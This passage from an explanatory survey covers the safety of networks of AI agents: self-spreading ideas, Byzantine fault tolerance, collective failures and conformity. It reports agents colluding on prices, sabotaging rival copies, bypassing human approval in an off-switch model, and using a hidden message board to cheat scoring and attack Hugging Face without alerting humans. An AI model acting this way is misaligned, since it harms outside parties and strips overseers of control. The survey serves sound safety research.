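In recent experiments with stronger models, spread was more limited and easier to stop. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. Some were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were dangerous, such as the belief that AI should dominate humans. In one setting, six agents worked together on software. In the other, agents met in pairs and kept between meetings only what they had saved in files. The paper notes that an idea tends to spread if each agent meets more than 1/x others, where x is the chance of passing it on at one meeting. This is again the condition that R exceeds 1.

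That chance depended heavily on where an agent had saved the idea. Agents that had written it into the file containing their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough for an outbreak. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17% of meetings, so they would need six each. Operators could therefore lower R considerably by preventing agents from editing their own instructions.

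Susceptibility also varied between models, and more capable models were not always less susceptible. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. In the software team, few agents adopted an idea if it had to pass through an intermediary to reach them. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even to versions the researchers had developed to overcome the warning. Many warned agents persuaded the agent that had approached them to delete the idea.

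Papadopoulos and colleagues also found no sign that any idea had spread very successfully on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, although some users had tried to spread them. They call the risk "real but currently limited". But they had bred most of the ideas on two models and tested them in artificial settings, so other ideas might spread more successfully. They also warn that once an idea has taken hold, an operator may have to reset most of the affected agents at once to keep it from returning.

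Other kinds of influence may be harder to block because no message contains a recognizable harmful idea. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a hidden bias and found that it weakened along a chain of six agents but was often still measurable at the end. Its effect on truthfulness, tested with three agents, was statistically clear but small, at most 1.8 percentage points. Each agent in a chain influences only one other, so the bias might not fade in a denser network. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson considers such influence much harder to filter or monitor than openly stated ideas, and notes that one of the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

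General reminders seem to work less well than specific warnings. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), ordinary LLM agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. Repeating the agents' original instructions often made this worse.

Agents can also influence later agents that they never interact with directly. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could pass harmful goals to later agents through stored memory. Having another LLM audit the memory cut the success rate from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory cut it to 11% but not to zero, because agents then used ordinary files. If these rates held at every hand-over, the number of agents with harmful goals would grow on average once each agent left its files to two successors with no defence, three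 with the auditor, or ten with the memory removed. A defence that stops the spread when each agent has one successor can therefore fail when many agents read the same files.

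## How many faulty or hostile agents a network can tolerate

In the contagion models, an agent in error behaves predictably, for instance by passing on a false claim with a fixed probability. But an attacker who takes over agents can make them do whatever causes the most damage. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may do anything, including telling different lies to different neighbours. Worst-case guarantees hold whatever the Byzantine agents do, as long as there are no more than f of them.

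### Agreement among agents that may lie

The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). A general sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of the officers, perhaps including the general, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the general is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Lamport and colleagues proved that without signed messages, reaching agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 participants, and that this many are enough if everyone can message everyone else. The company's thousand agents could therefore reach agreement despite 333 Byzantine agents, but not 334.

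Three agents cannot tolerate even one traitor. Suppose agent A tells B and C whether to delete a customer's account, and B and C then tell each other what A said. A tells B to delete the account, but C reports that A said to keep it. B cannot tell whether C is lying or A gave them different instructions. Since A may be honest, B has to follow the instruction it received from A, and C has to do the same. If A is the traitor, it can tell B to delete the account and C to keep it, and the two honest agents will do different things.

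A fourth agent, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A said, and each acts on the majority of the three reports. If C lies, B and D each still have two true reports and one false one. If A is the traitor, B, C and D are all honest, so they see the same three reports and make the same decision.

The limit for larger groups follows from the three-agent case. If nine agents could tolerate three traitors, then three agents could each simulate three of the nine and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

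With ten agents, up to three of them traitors, the original procedure needs more than 3,000 messages to convey one order with this protection. Unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit, because B and C can show each other the conflicting orders that A signed. Neither method checks whether the order is correct, so if A is honest but mistaken, the others will all act on its mistake.

When some agents have no direct link, others must relay their messages and may alter them. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) cites a classic result that f hostile agents can prevent agreement unless every two agents are connected by at least 2f + 1 separate paths, which share no intermediate agents. Hostile agents can then corrupt at most f of the 2f + 1 copies of a message, so most copies arrive intact. With only 2f paths, there can be as many false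 copies as true ones. A ring has only two separate paths between any two agents, and a chain, star or tree has only one, so none of these networks can guarantee agreement if even one agent is hostile.

### Discarding extreme values

To use separate paths, agents need to know how the network is laid out. LeBlanc and colleagues analysed a simpler rule for agents that know only their neighbours. Each agent holds a number, such as a price estimate, and updates it in rounds. In each round, it discards the f highest of its neighbours' numbers that are above its own and the f lowest of those below its own. If there are fewer than f on either side, it discards all the numbers on that side. It then averages the remaining numbers with its own.

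Suppose f is 1 and an agent with the number 10 has neighbours reporting 9, 11, 12 and 1,000. It discards 9 and 1,000 and moves to 11, the average of 10, 11 and 12. Without the filter it would have moved to about 208. In any graph where no honest agent has more than f bad neighbours, every number left after filtering lies within the range of the honest agents' numbers. A hostile agent can still influence where in that range the group ends up.

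The graph determines whether the honest agents ever agree. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives an example in which many links do not help. A thousand agents are split into two groups of 500, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. Any two agents are connected by at least 500 separate paths, which would be enough to withstand 249 hostile agents if the agents knew the network. If one group starts at 10, the other starts at 20, and every agent filters with f = 1, each agent discards the only number it receives from the other group. The two groups therefore never agree, even though no agent is hostile.

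LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a property called robustness to rule out such graphs. A graph is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The graph in the example is only 1-robust. If a graph is (2f + 1)-robust and every honest agent has at most f bad neighbours, the honest agents' numbers always converge. An agent may discard up to 2f numbers, so it needs 2f + 1 neighbours outside its group to be sure of using at least one of their numbers.

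A network can tolerate f Byzantine agents exactly when its honest agents and the links among them form an (f + 1)-robust graph. A complete graph's robustness is half its number of agents, rounded up. If f of the N agents in a complete graph are Byzantine, the remaining N − f are robust enough when N is at least 3f + 1, which is the limit Lamport and colleagues found.

Checking a large network for robustness can be impractical. Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every graph. Building a robust network is easier. LeBlanc and colleagues showed that an r-robust network stays r-robust if each new agent links to at least r existing ones. Each new agent therefore needs only three links to maintain the 3-robustness required for f = 1, however large the network becomes.

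When links form at random, some agents end up with too few by chance, so the average has to rise with N. Zhang and colleagues proved that large random graphs become r-robust at an average degree of about

ln N + (r − 1) ln ln N.

For r = 3, this is 11 links per agent at N = 1,000 and 19 at N = 1,000,000, although the result is exact only as N approaches infinity.

### From a fixed number of bad agents to a probability

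An operator rarely knows f in advance. Suppose an attacker takes over each agent with probability p = 0.1. The table gives the chance that a group has more bad agents than it can tolerate without signatures. The last column uses the common-shock model with ρ = 0.1.

| Number of agents | Bad agents tolerated | Too many bad, independent | Too many bad, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 5.7% |
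| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 31 | 10 | 1 in 8,000 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 33 | 1 in 14 billion | 1.0% |

A standard bound explains the rapid fall in the third column. If agents go bad independently, the chance that at least a fraction x of them are bad, for x above p, is at most exp(−ND), where

D = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

D, the relative entropy, measures how far x is from p. For x = 1/3 and p = 0.1, D is about 0.2, so the chance for a hundred agents is less than 2 in a billion.

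The last column levels off at ρp, or 1%, which is the chance that all the agents become faulty or hostile together. This can happen, for example, when one malicious message hijacks every copy of a model.

The same happens with the company's agents, if a harmful error counts as Byzantine behaviour. With p = 0.001 for each agent, more than one of four agents would make a harmful error on 1 task in 167,000 if their errors were independent, but on 1 in 9,500 if the correlation between errors were ρ = 0.1.

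### Why local rules need more links in larger networks

Even if only a few agents in a network of a hundred are bad, they can make up most of one agent's neighbours. If each agent has ten links and each neighbour is bad with probability p = 0.1, about one agent in 600 has at least five bad neighbours. That is one or two agents on average in a network of a thousand, and about 1,600 in a network of a million. Such an agent could be misled if it trusts the majority of its neighbours.

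The bound for a single neighbourhood and the union bound together give the number of links needed. With x = 1/2, the relative entropy becomes

D = ½ ln(1/(2p)) + ½ ln(1/(2(1 − p))),

which is 0.51 at p = 0.1. An agent with d links has at least half bad neighbours with probability at most exp(−dD), so the chance that this happens anywhere in the network is at most N exp(−dD). To keep that chance at or below δ, it is enough that

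d ≥ ln(N/δ)/D.

For 99% confidence that every neighbourhood is mostly honest, δ is 0.01. By the formula, each agent then needs about 23 links at N = 1,000 and about 36 at one million. Using exact binomial probabilities for each neighbourhood lowers these figures to 19 and 31. With p = 0.001, the formula gives only 5 and 7.

Bhandari and Vaidya (2007) proved in *Reliable Broadcast in Wireless Networks with Probabilistic Failures* that reliable broadcast among N radio nodes on a square grid requires the number of neighbours per node to grow in proportion to ln N. It also requires each node's probability of failure to be below 1/2. The proof assumes that nodes fail independently and that failed nodes behave in the worst possible way, except that they cannot impersonate others or send different messages to different neighbours.

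They also gave a simple rule that works when nodes have enough neighbours. A node next to the source accepts the source's message directly. Any other node accepts a message once more than half of the nodes in one quarter of its neighbourhood have repeated it. Their proof requires an honest majority in every quarter, which takes many more links, about 108 per node for a thousand nodes and 216 for a million when p = 0.1.

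More links can also help errors spread. In the earlier example with aτ = 0.05, 23 links give a reproduction number of 1.15 and 36 links give 1.8, both above the threshold of 1. The company's agents, with 5 or 7 links, would stay well below it.

How serious the conflict is depends on how agents treat their neighbours' claims. Those reproduction numbers apply when a single neighbour can convince an agent, whereas an agent that filters with f = 3 ignores a false extreme value held by three neighbours or fewer. But Zhang and colleagues point out that robustness also helps spread anything that agents adopt once r of their neighbours have it. A robust network can therefore resist a few lying agents and still quickly spread an error that many agents share.

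### Filtering answers in words

An agent can sort prices and discard the extremes, but it can't do the same with explanations of why a payment failed, because they have no numerical order. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which agents score the answers instead. Each agent first answers the question alone. It then rates its own answer and each neighbour's between 0 and 1, following a prompt that tells it to solve the problem independently before judging. It discards up to f of the answers it rated below its own, starting with the worst, and reconsiders its answer in light of the rest. With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 model calls instead of seven.

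SAC requires only an (f + 1)-robust graph, not a (2f + 1)-robust one, because agents discard only the lowest-scoring answers. This condition guarantees that every agent keeps at least one neighbour's answer and that discarding messages does not split the network into isolated parts. Lee and colleagues also proved that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score that agent gave to any reliable agent's answer. This does not guarantee that the kept answers are correct, because an agent that misjudges answers could discard every correct one and keep one from a hostile agent.

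The experiments compared SAC with CP-WBFT, an earlier method in which agents give more weight to neighbours that report high confidence. Hostile agents exploited this by always claiming complete confidence. Most tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile one, with f = 3 because weak agents also counted as faulty. The HMMT-25 test used four strong agents and three hostile ones. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy in a complete graph before and after six rounds of communication.

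| Test | Strong agents' model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics) | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

SAC prevented the collapse that CP-WBFT suffered, but in four of the five tests, including HMMT-25, the strong agents still ended up less accurate than they had been alone. Weak agents gained more from communication. On MATH-500, their accuracy rose from 42% to 55%.

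Results were similar in sparser graphs and in a small test with nine agents. But every graph satisfied the robustness condition, so the experiments did not test whether SAC fails without it.

Three hostile agents out of seven exceeds the one-third limit, but this does not contradict Lamport and colleagues, because their limit applies to agents that depend on one another's reports and face the worst possible attack. Here, the strong agents could solve most of the problems themselves, and the attack was crude. The hostile agents sent answers that a weak model had given to unrelated questions. Lee and colleagues did not test plausible wrong solutions written for the question at hand, which a real attacker could send. They also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and so stay wrong.

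Persuasion can also turn honest agents into faulty ones. The one-third limit still holds if f includes every agent that departs from the protocol for any reason, but f is then much harder to predict. Because the limit still holds, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) seems to go too far in concluding that classical guarantees do not apply to networks of LLM agents. Its reasons include the agents' random outputs and the growth in the number of compromised agents as an attack spreads. A hundred agents can withstand ten hostile ones, but if each of the ten persuades three others to stop following the protocol, 40 agents are faulty and the guarantee no longer applies.

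LLM agents may also fail to carry out a protocol when nobody is attacking them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on any one of the numbers they had initially proposed. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another, and each saw every message. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without hostile agents reached a valid agreement within 50 rounds. The success rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16.

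The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention traitors, but in only 59.1% when they warned of possible traitors. When Berdoz and colleagues added actual hostile agents, the agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to an invalid number.

Both models were small, and larger ones might do better. But without hostile agents, an ordinary program could solve the task in one round by choosing the lowest proposal. Designers can avoid many of these failures by using ordinary software to exchange and count the votes, and LLMs only to decide what to propose.

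## Failures that no single agent commits

The failures described so far happen because some agents do something wrong, whether by chance, under their neighbours' influence or on an attacker's orders. A system can also fail when every agent follows its rules.

Suppose a hundred agents share a database, and each agent may use up to 2% of the database's capacity. If they all use their full allowance at once, demand is twice the capacity and the database stops responding. No agent has exceeded its limit, so the per-agent failure probability p is zero, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives a zero probability of system failure too. Both that formula and the union bound assume that the system fails only if at least one agent does, which is false here. No per-agent failure probability can describe this risk, because one agent using 2% of the database is harmless.

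A limit of 2% per agent is always safe for up to 50 agents. Above that critical size, the risk depends on how often the agents are busy at the same time. Suppose each of the hundred agents uses its full allowance 30% of the time and nothing otherwise, so that average demand is 60% of capacity. Demand then exceeds capacity only about 1 time in 110,000 if their busy periods are independent, but 30% of the time if they all follow the same schedule. In the common-shock model with ρ = 0.1, it exceeds capacity 3% of the time. Similarity between agents can therefore be dangerous even when none of them makes a mistake.

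Anderson calls safety "non-compositional" when a group lacks a safety property that each of its members has. Attackers can exploit this. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers used one Claude agent to split the work into innocent-looking tasks, which other Claude agents carried out. Safeguards that judged each task separately did not stop the campaign.

### Counting pairs and groups

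Some failures need particular combinations of agents, such as two that edit the same file or three that fix a price. N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs and 2^N possible groups, counting single agents and the empty group. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,024 groups, while a thousand form 499,500 pairs and about 10^301 groups.

These figures count opportunities for failure, but the failure rate also depends on how likely each pair or group is to fail, and for most of them that chance may be zero. If every pair had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful conflict on each task, ten agents would have a conflict about once in 22,000 tasks, and a thousand agents about once in two tasks. But if the thousand agents formed a ring and only neighbours could conflict, they would have one only about once in a thousand tasks.

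The number of possible groups is an even worse measure of the risk, because most groups never do anything together. If the agents are interchangeable copies, groups of the same size also behave alike, so there are only N sizes to consider.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several experiments in which groups of Claude agents failed in ways that a test of one agent would miss. Only the game-building experiment compared results for different numbers of agents.

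| Experiment | Number of agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building a game | 10 to 80, compared | Share of merged work fell, steeply for older models |
| Naming a line of work | 30 | 18 chose the same name |
| Using a shared job queue | Not stated | 117 of 2.4 million requests succeeded |
| Setting prices | 3 to 8, not compared | Sellers colluded |
| Pooling private facts | 4 | Most models' groups usually missed the better option |
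| Following conflicting instructions | 3 | Agents sabotaged one another |

In the game experiment, a swarm of agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. They submitted changes as pull requests, which became part of the game only once an agent merged them into the main version. As swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of pull requests that were merged fell, and the drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them, while newer models merged most of theirs.

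The number of pairs of agents whose changes could conflict rose from 45 to 3,160 over this range, but with the newer models the amount of finished work did not fall much. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while also doing substantial work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate did not mean that the product was good.

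In an early version of this experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work in the repository) "mvp-game-loop", so at least 153 of the 435 pairs of agents clashed. The name was sensible and would have caused no trouble for an agent working alone. In the job-queue experiment, agents that could not communicate had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. Asking often can help one agent, but it blocks the queue when all of them do it, and in one run the system accepted only about one request in 20,000.

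Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly because they will have different contexts and developers. It also suggests letting agents agree on common rules in a forum, although the success of this approach depends on the model and its instructions.

Communication can also create a failure. In the pricing experiments, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximize its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so competition pushes the price down to cost. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A monitor could find the explicit agreement in one agent's messages. But matching a competitor's published price is ordinary behaviour for one seller,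 and it harms buyers only when all the sellers do it.

In theory, collusion becomes harder with more sellers. Suppose N sellers share a total profit of 1 per round. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly the whole profit once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, a seller that keeps colluding earns 1/(N(1 − δ)) on average, so colluding is worthwhile if

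δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

The required probability is 67% for three sellers and 88% for eight. Anthropic did not separate its results by the number of sellers, so they do not show whether Claude agents follow this pattern.

A group can also choose wrongly even when its members together know enough to choose correctly. In another experiment, four agents discussed two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. In 400 trials per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running other models. Four random votes would produce such a majority 31% of the time.

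Making agents more willing to believe one another could help such groups but would expose them to liars. Anthropic also tested agents that relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' decision accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

In the last experiment, three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, so at most one could succeed. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. Individual agents committed these harmful acts, but an agent working alone would have had no rival to sabotage, so nobody would have predicted them from p.

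Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end. A truce did not always serve the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents abandoned their instructions.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

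Safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group.

They start from a model with one agent, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. Acting brings a profit u, which may be negative and which the agent does not know. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as profitable as either alternative. The human knows u but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

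e^(u/β)/(e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent that is less certain about the outcome has more to gain from asking.

In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Both agents want to maximize the firm's profit, but each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to lose 0.48. Both agents are just under the limit of 0.5 that applies when σ = β = 1, so each is individually corrigible. If the other campaign is certain not to run, an agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching.

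If both campaigns run, they share one budget and the profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The table gives the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by launching, whether agent 2 launches or waits. Agent 2 can foresee this and launches too, because 0.10 is better than 0.03. Both agents bypass the manager, although each would expect a higher profit if both waited. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

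When the other agent launches, an agent remains corrigible if and only if the profit added by its own launch satisfies the inequality above. For agent 1, this added profit is 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 0.32. The limit is then only 0.16, so agent 1 launches without asking.

If the total profit is the sum of the two campaigns' profits, the added profit is u₁ whatever the other agent does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group, for any N. But the result can fail if the total differs even slightly from that sum. For example, if running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign expects to add 0.55, above the limit of 0.5.

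The model assumes one human and agents that choose simultaneously, do not communicate, and know each other's beliefs. The failure also depends on human error. If the manager always chose the most profitable option, waiting would never be worse than launching. The theorem proves that such failures are possible but does not estimate how often real AI agents would behave this way.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give a simpler illustration outside their formal model. Two nations' AI systems detect a cyberthreat. If both wait for human approval, each nation gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should therefore wait if it expects the other to wait, and act if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act.

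With more systems, that chance could be high even if each one is unlikely to act. Suppose the same payoffs applied whenever at least one other system acted, and each system acted independently with probability 1%. With 111 systems, the chance that at least one of the others acts would exceed two-thirds, so none of them would have reason to wait.

### When the designed graph is not the real one

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five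 days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

The agents created the board inside a shared service for installing software, where any participant could read what the others wrote. This potentially linked 1,200 agents in about 719,000 pairs, although on paper every agent had degree zero and no error should have been able to spread from one to another. A hierarchy also emerged. METR and Redwood Research estimate that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it.

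OpenAI had unknowingly erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the service a few days before, but the agents soon created a new one. Anderson describes a similar hidden link in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, where copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. An operator mapping the links between agents therefore has to check services with no messaging function as well as shared files.

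The board also gave the agents abilities they lacked individually. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks to gather information for the others.

### Whether the group made its members worse

The board may have made the agents behave worse, or it may have gathered agents that were already misbehaving. Anderson thinks the public evidence suggests that the group made its members behave worse, but finds it unclear how much worse.

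Agents joined the attack quickly, which is one sign that they influenced each other. On 11 July, after one agent reported a breakthrough, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back, and none tried to alert a human. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that messages on the board led agents to see themselves as members of a collective, and that these agents then passed this identity on to others.

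The breakthrough could also have attracted agents that already had a reason to attack. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak found that 97 sought information about the scoring program or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail.

There is strong evidence that the board attracted an unusual set of agents. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved before. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Unauthorized communication had become more serious before the attack, while OpenAI was training the main model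 involved.

This selection is a better explanation of which agents found the board than of what they did there, because an agent willing to cheat on a test may not be willing to attack an outside company. The board could also have made an attack possible without changing any agent's goals, because agents shared methods that most of them had not discovered themselves. Agents sometimes restrained each other too. One agent asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering.

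Separating these effects would require running the same agents on the same tasks with and without a board. The investigators could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* reports a similar comparison in a much milder setting. A simulated organisation of AI agents gradually produced false records, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. This supports the idea that a group can behave worse than its members, but not that talking to peers makes an agent more willing to attack others.

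Making individual agents less willing to leave their assigned task should help under either explanation. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions from its public coding product could cut the main problem, the tendency to break into systems outside the task, to less than 1% of its earlier level.

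## Very large populations

If agents are similar and meet at random, the population as a whole often becomes easier to predict as it grows, because chance differences between agents cancel out. This is true even though nobody can list every way a million agents might interact. Mathematicians describe such a population by its mean-field limit, the equations for the fraction of agents in each state as N goes to infinity. Gu and colleagues used this approach to model the spread of infectious images. In their model, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 1/R.

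### From many agents to one equation

Suppose each of the company's agents either asks a person before deleting records or deletes them at once, and treats the other agents' habits as a guide. Let x be the share of agents that ask. At each step, one random agent looks at what the others do and decides afresh, choosing to ask with probability P(x). The share x rises by 1/N if that agent used to delete at once and now asks, which happens with probability (1 − x)P(x). It falls by 1/N if the agent used to ask and now deletes at once, which happens with probability x(1 − P(x)). The expected change is the difference, (P(x) − x)/N. In a round of N steps, each agent decides once on average, so if t counts rounds,

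dx/dt = P(x) − x.

The mathematician Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that, over any fixed period, populations of this kind follow such equations more and more closely as N grows. The random deviations are typically of order 1/√N, as they are for the fraction of independent agents that fail.

The shape of P(x) determines where the population ends up. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured it for nine LLMs. They showed an agent a list of other agents' opinions on a two-sided question, such as cats or dogs, and asked which opinion it supported. For almost all models and questions, the answers fitted the curve

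P(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2c(2x − 1 + h))).

Here h is the model's bias towards one opinion, and c is its conformity, meaning how strongly it follows the majority. Without bias, an even split is always a balance point, where P(x) = x. If c is below 1, it is the only balance point, and the population returns to it after any disturbance. If c is above 1, the even split is unstable because a small lead for either side grows. The population then moves to one of two stable states, each with a majority for one opinion. At c = 2, that majority is about 98% of agents.

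### When the predictable outcome is the bad one

A bias towards the safe option does not guarantee that a population will choose it. With c = 2 and h = 0.1, the equation has stable states at x = 98.7% and x = 3.5%, and an unstable balance point at about 40%. If half of the agents ask a person, the next agent to decide asks with probability 60%, so the share rises towards 98.7%. If 30% ask, that probability is only 23%, so the share falls until nearly all agents delete records without asking.

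In a small population, the share can cross 40% by chance. The table gives the probability that the population settles on asking and the average time it takes to recover when nearly every agent deletes at once.

| Number of agents | Settles on asking, starting at 50% | Settles on asking, starting at 30% | Rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 30% | about 110 |
| 100 | 98% | 3% | about 140 million |
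| 1,000 | almost certain | practically never | about 10^70 |

With a thousand agents, an engineer can predict the outcome almost perfectly from the starting share, but a population with a starting share of 30% will almost certainly end in the dangerous state. A guarantee about large populations therefore needs to cover which stable state the population will reach as well as how closely it will follow the equation.

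The last column shows rare jumps between stable states. The group recovers only when many agents happen to go against the majority at about the same time, and the average wait for this grows exponentially with N, roughly as e^(0.16N) in this example. The equation leaves these jumps out, so it is accurate only over a fixed period. For ten agents, it makes the dangerous state look permanent, although the state lasts only about a hundred rounds. With a thousand agents the state is effectively permanent, so an operator who had watched a group of ten recover by itself would be wrong to expect the same of the full deployment.

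De Marzo and colleagues worked out when a population can get stuck on the opinion it is biased against. This requires c to be above 1 and the size of the bias to be below

√(1 − 1/c) − artanh(√(1 − 1/c))/c,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. At c = 2 the limit is 0.27. Agents that choose the safe option almost three-quarters of the time when opinion is evenly split can therefore still get stuck on the unsafe one.

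More than 60% of the 100 opinion pairs met this condition for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To test the formula, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The groups mostly stayed there when the formula predicted they could and recovered when it predicted they could not.

Temporary outside pressure can also have a permanent effect. In one experiment, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them, and the group kept the new opinion. For some opinion pairs, adding a number of agents equal to less than 10% of the group was enough to change its opinion permanently. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, however, even 225 added agents had no lasting effect, because the model's bias was too strong for the group to get stuck. Banerjee and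 Moghaddas found the same persistence in their smaller simulations, but this study has a formula that predicts when to expect it.

The agents in these experiments were given only a list of opinions. They could not check facts, exchange arguments or remember what they had said before, and some of the choices were harmless, such as tea or coffee. In the study, a group counts as "misaligned" if it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split, whether or not the opinion it holds is harmful.

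### A naming game with up to a million agents

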